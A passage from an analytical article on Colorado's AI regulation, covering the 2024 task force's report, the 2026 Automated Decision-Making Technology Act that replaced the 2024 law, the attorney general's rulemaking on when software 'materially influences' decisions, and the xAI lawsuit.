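Members could have returned to these subjects later, because the legislature had directed the task force to keep meeting "as necessary" after it reported. According to Byte Back, however, the January hearing was to be the last. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force* page listed no hearing dates and announced that the Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform (COPRRR) was reviewing whether to continue or abolish the task force. COPRRR's *Reviews in Progress* appears to list this review as "Artificial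 Intelligence & Biometric Technologies". Under the 2024 bill, the task force's legal authority expires on 1 September 2027.

### How others read the report

Byte Back concluded that the task force had "found little to agree on" and that industry and public interest groups were still deeply divided. The report largely supports this criticism, since the only changes that appeared to have consensus were minor, and the report did not name them. Privacy Daily summarized the outcome as a recommendation for more meetings.

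White and Koskey were more favorable. They thought the report "sketches out a roadmap" for legislators, who could begin with the easy fixes and work toward compromise on the rest. They also pointed out that some changes could not be made separately because they affected other provisions. This second point is the better argument for the report, because the December markups already showed each side's demands but went through the act clause by clause, without setting out which concessions might depend on others. The roadmap was still hard to follow, since the task force had not named the easy fixes and had identified issues to negotiate together without proposing the terms of a bargain.

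The act's start date was among the disputed issues on which task force members could make no substantive recommendation. Data Privacy and Security Insider incorrectly reported that the task force had recommended reconsidering the date.

Attorney General Phil Weiser had told Privacy Daily that his office would write its rules after lawmakers made any changes to the act that year. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, so the further negotiations the report recommended would leave his office less time to write those rules and companies less time to prepare for them.

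## What later legislation did with the disputed points

Legislators took 15 months and three bills to settle the points the task force had left open. Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25-318 to amend the 2024 act, but it failed in committee in May 2025. In a special session that August, legislators passed Senate Bill 25B-004, which in its final form delayed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The governor's working group published a replacement framework in March 2026. Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 act) on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect.

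Unlike the task force, the working group included no legislators, which Titone attributed to open meeting laws. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU was among those who served on both.

The working group also proposed a replacement for the whole law, which the task force had not done. Parts of the proposal passed into the 2026 act with little change. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* lists provisions including three years of record-keeping, a single combined notice for credit decisions, and rules from the attorney general on what to tell people after an unfavorable decision. All three are in the act. Rodriguez, Titone and the Republican senator Mark Baisley, three of the task force's four legislators, sponsored the act.

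### Which systems the law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced "substantial factor" with a new test, "materially influence". Software materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. Scoring, ranking and recommending all count as affecting it. The new test is narrower in that respect than the 2024 act's, which required only that an output could alter the outcome. But it is no longer confined to AI and covers any "automated decision-making technology", defined as technology that computes an output from personal data to help make a decision about someone.

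The test is closer to what the public interest groups wanted. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that the threshold was much lower than California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A Colorado employer can fall under the law even if a manager weighs a résumé score alongside interviews.

The trade groups gained more from the exclusions. The act excludes routine scheduling, which removes most of the doubt about software that assigns shifts. It also excludes advertising and product recommendations, which probably ends the argument over Ibotta's discounts. Legal services are no longer on the list of consequential decisions. Health care providers and insurers are largely exempt except as employers, although the insurers' exemption depends on a separate state law on their use of algorithms. Lenders did not get the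 blanket exemption the trade groups had requested for them, but they can use one notice to satisfy both federal credit law and the act.

### Discrimination and the duty of care

In December 2024 the trade groups wanted to limit the duty of care to known risks, and the coalition wanted to replace it with a ban on discriminatory systems. Legislators instead deleted the duty and the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and left discrimination to existing law.

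The act does address who is responsible under that existing law. Developers and deployers may both be liable when software materially influences a discriminatory decision, each in proportion to its fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, marketed or contracted for, or if a similar condition is met. Neither can generally use a contract to pass on liability for its own discriminatory conduct.

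This outcome is much closer to the position of the industry trade groups, which had wanted discrimination to mean a violation of existing law and developers to be responsible only for intended and contracted uses. But the groups did not get a safe harbor, so complying with the 2026 act is no defense to a discrimination claim.

Legislators removed the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programs. This went further than the trade groups' own draft, which asked only to limit assessments to one a year and to presume that a recognized risk management framework was good enough. Legislators also dropped the requirement to report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general, as the trade groups had proposed. The law now does not require companies to look for bias before using a system or to tell the state if they find any.

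### Small businesses, cure periods and trade secrets

The 2026 act has no small-business exemption and applies to organizations of any size, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy profession's association IAPP. This formally gives the coalition what it wanted, but small deployers lost little because legislators abolished for everyone the requirements that the old exemption had covered.

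Legislators compromised on the right to cure. Before suing, the attorney general must give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation, but only if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. Companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this protection, and the provision expires on 1 January 2030. The trade groups had wanted a permanent, automatic 90-day cure period. The result is close to Rodriguez's original 2024 bill, except that the cure period will be available for three years instead of one. Legislators also removed the 2024 act's separate defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations. The coalition had asked only for it to be restricted.

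The 2024 compromise on trade secrets largely survived. Companies may withhold trade secrets and information that other laws protect, but a developer that does so must tell the deployer, and a deployer that does so must tell the consumer. The act leaves out the trade groups' broader wording and keeps the exemption, which the coalition had threatened to try to repeal.

### Appeals and explanations

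The new law also keeps the right to appeal to a human, in a revised form. After an adverse outcome, a consumer may ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply defer to the software. These requirements are more demanding than those for an appeal under the 2024 act. The new law does not include the trade groups' idea of sending complaints to the attorney general instead.

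Deployers must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the later act does not define. The 2024 act required review wherever it was technically feasible. Human review is nearly always feasible, but a company with thousands of applicants can argue that reviewing them all costs too much. The coalition had objected most to exemptions that let companies judge for themselves whether they applied, and legislators replaced one such exemption with another.

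Consumers also lost some of the information they would have received. Before a decision, a deployer can now give notice through a prominent public posting or link. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the software's role in it, but the statute no longer expressly requires it to give the principal reasons. Consumers can still correct wrong personal data, though not a score or prediction derived from it.

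### Rules, dates and lawsuits

The attorney general must write rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027 and may write others to "implement and clarify" the act. That wording somewhat favors the trade groups, which had wanted rules that implemented the law without adding requirements. However, legislators also let the attorney general clarify "materially influence", including by creating presumptions, so the attorney general can now settle part of the dispute that had divided the task force most directly.

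The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a month before the date that the trade groups had requested in 2024.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it creates no new private right of action, though existing rights to sue under other laws remain. The coalition therefore lost on both private lawsuits and enforcement by district attorneys. For 2026–27 legislators gave the Department of Law, the attorney general's office, $46,190 for the act, a small budget for overseeing every employer, landlord and lender in the state that uses such software. They assumed the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

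Suppose again that an employer's software has wrongly marked down 150 applicants over the age of 50. Under the 2026 act, the employer would not have had to test for this. The rejected applicants would receive a description of the score's role, so unlike many applicants today, they would know that software had played a part. They could request a human review, but none would learn that the other 149 had also been marked down. The attorney general could act if the employer failed to send the disclosures, but would need another law to pursue the bias. The applicants could sue for age discrimination under existing law and might also sue the software's developer.

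### A retreat or a workable law?

One reading of the new law is that Colorado gave up on preventing algorithmic discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" and lists what legislators left out, including the duty of care. The laws' names also fit this reading. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) refers to the 2024 law as the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act" and to its replacement as the "Automated Decision-Making Technology Act".

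PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes the other view, presenting the new law as a shift from regulating technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) similarly calls it "narrower and more operational". There is a good case for this view, because a company can tell more easily whether it has sent a notice than whether it has taken reasonable care. People also cannot challenge a decision if they do not know how a company made it.

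PYMNTS's point about outcomes is only half right, though. An adverse outcome triggers the duty to disclose, but the act does not penalize a discriminatory one. The act is plainly weaker than before at preventing discrimination, since it removed every duty to look for it. It still keeps much of what the coalition defended on notice and review, and it covers more software than California's rules do. The usefulness of notice and review will depend on whether individual complaints can expose a pattern of bias that no company is required to measure.

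### What else pushed legislators

The task force's report contained no advice on the seven firm disagreements, so it cannot explain these choices by itself. When Polis signed the 2024 act, he objected to its treatment of unintentional discrimination, and a group he had convened produced the replacement framework. Legislators also had to decide before their spring session ended, because the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 and companies would otherwise have had to comply with a law that its author had promised to revise.

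Federal pressure grew while the working group was meeting. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and specifically criticized Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." Legislators removed that concept five months later. The timing suggests that the order influenced them, but industry had asked for a narrower definition a year before it, so the order may only have strengthened an existing argument.

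Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The lawsuit came too late to shape the working group's framework, which appeared in March, but it may have made legislators more eager to pass the replacement that spring, because repealing the 2024 act would weaken the case against it.

### The argument resumes in the attorney general's rules

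On 11 August 2026 the attorney general's office published draft rules and reopened the question of how much an output must matter. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for a "de minimis" factor, one too minor to count:

- Under Standard 1, an output would be de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It could still count even if other factors mattered more.
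- Under Standard 2, an output would be de minimis if it was "not a substantial factor". It might escape the law if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

Standard 2 revived the term that the task force had failed to agree on and legislators had removed. Both standards presumed that a score had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the score and the outcome was consistent with it. They differed mainly in how a company could rebut that presumption.

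A manager might see an applicant's score, read her work samples, interview her and then reject her. Under Standard 1, the employer would have a good rebuttal if the manager had recorded a judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, the employer could rely on the manager's review of the samples and interview if that review supported the outcome and the manager had the authority and expertise to decide. Most careful hiring could therefore fall outside the law under Standard 2. Fisher Phillips warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice between the standards would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

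The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore a requirement that the statute had dropped, that companies tell consumers the principal reasons for a decision. If a risk score was among those reasons, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how its software had influenced a decision would violate the rules, which is close to the coalition's demand that companies not use systems they cannot explain.

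An interim draft on 6 October adopted Standard 2. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce but criticized the presumption. He argued that it confused correlation with causation, because it would apply even when a manager independently reached the same conclusion as the software. The criticism is fair, but only the employer has the evidence to show that the manager's conclusion was independent. Crenshaw also objected to having to name every source of personal data and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

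Business and advocacy groups disagreed again at the hearing on 26 October. Business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, which filed comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the proposed rules a positive step. But its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

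The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November, according to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), but they were still not final on 3 December. As Staney quotes the rules, the presumption now applies when software produces a score or similar output about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, an employer can now cite a decision that departs from the output. It can also cite an independent review of substantial other information by a decision-maker who had enough time, authority and expertise.

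One example in the adopted rules is nearly identical to the case above. If a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and sees the AI scores, the presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. If the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no such defense.

Unlike New York City's hiring law, the adopted text puts the burden of proof on the company. But an employer that believes it can rebut the presumption may still decide the law does not apply and send no notice. Rejected applicants would then have no reason to complain, and the attorney general might never ask to see the evidence.

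### The lawsuit and the task force's own future

The xAI case was still open in December 2026. Staney reports that a court order in the case has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills also describes enforcement of the 2026 act as suspended, but says that xAI challenged the act's predecessor. The pause does not change the act's start date, so companies must still prepare for 1 January.

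The task force will expire on 1 September 2027 unless legislators renew it, and the 2027 session is the last regular session in which they can do so. COPRRR's review is meant to inform their decision.
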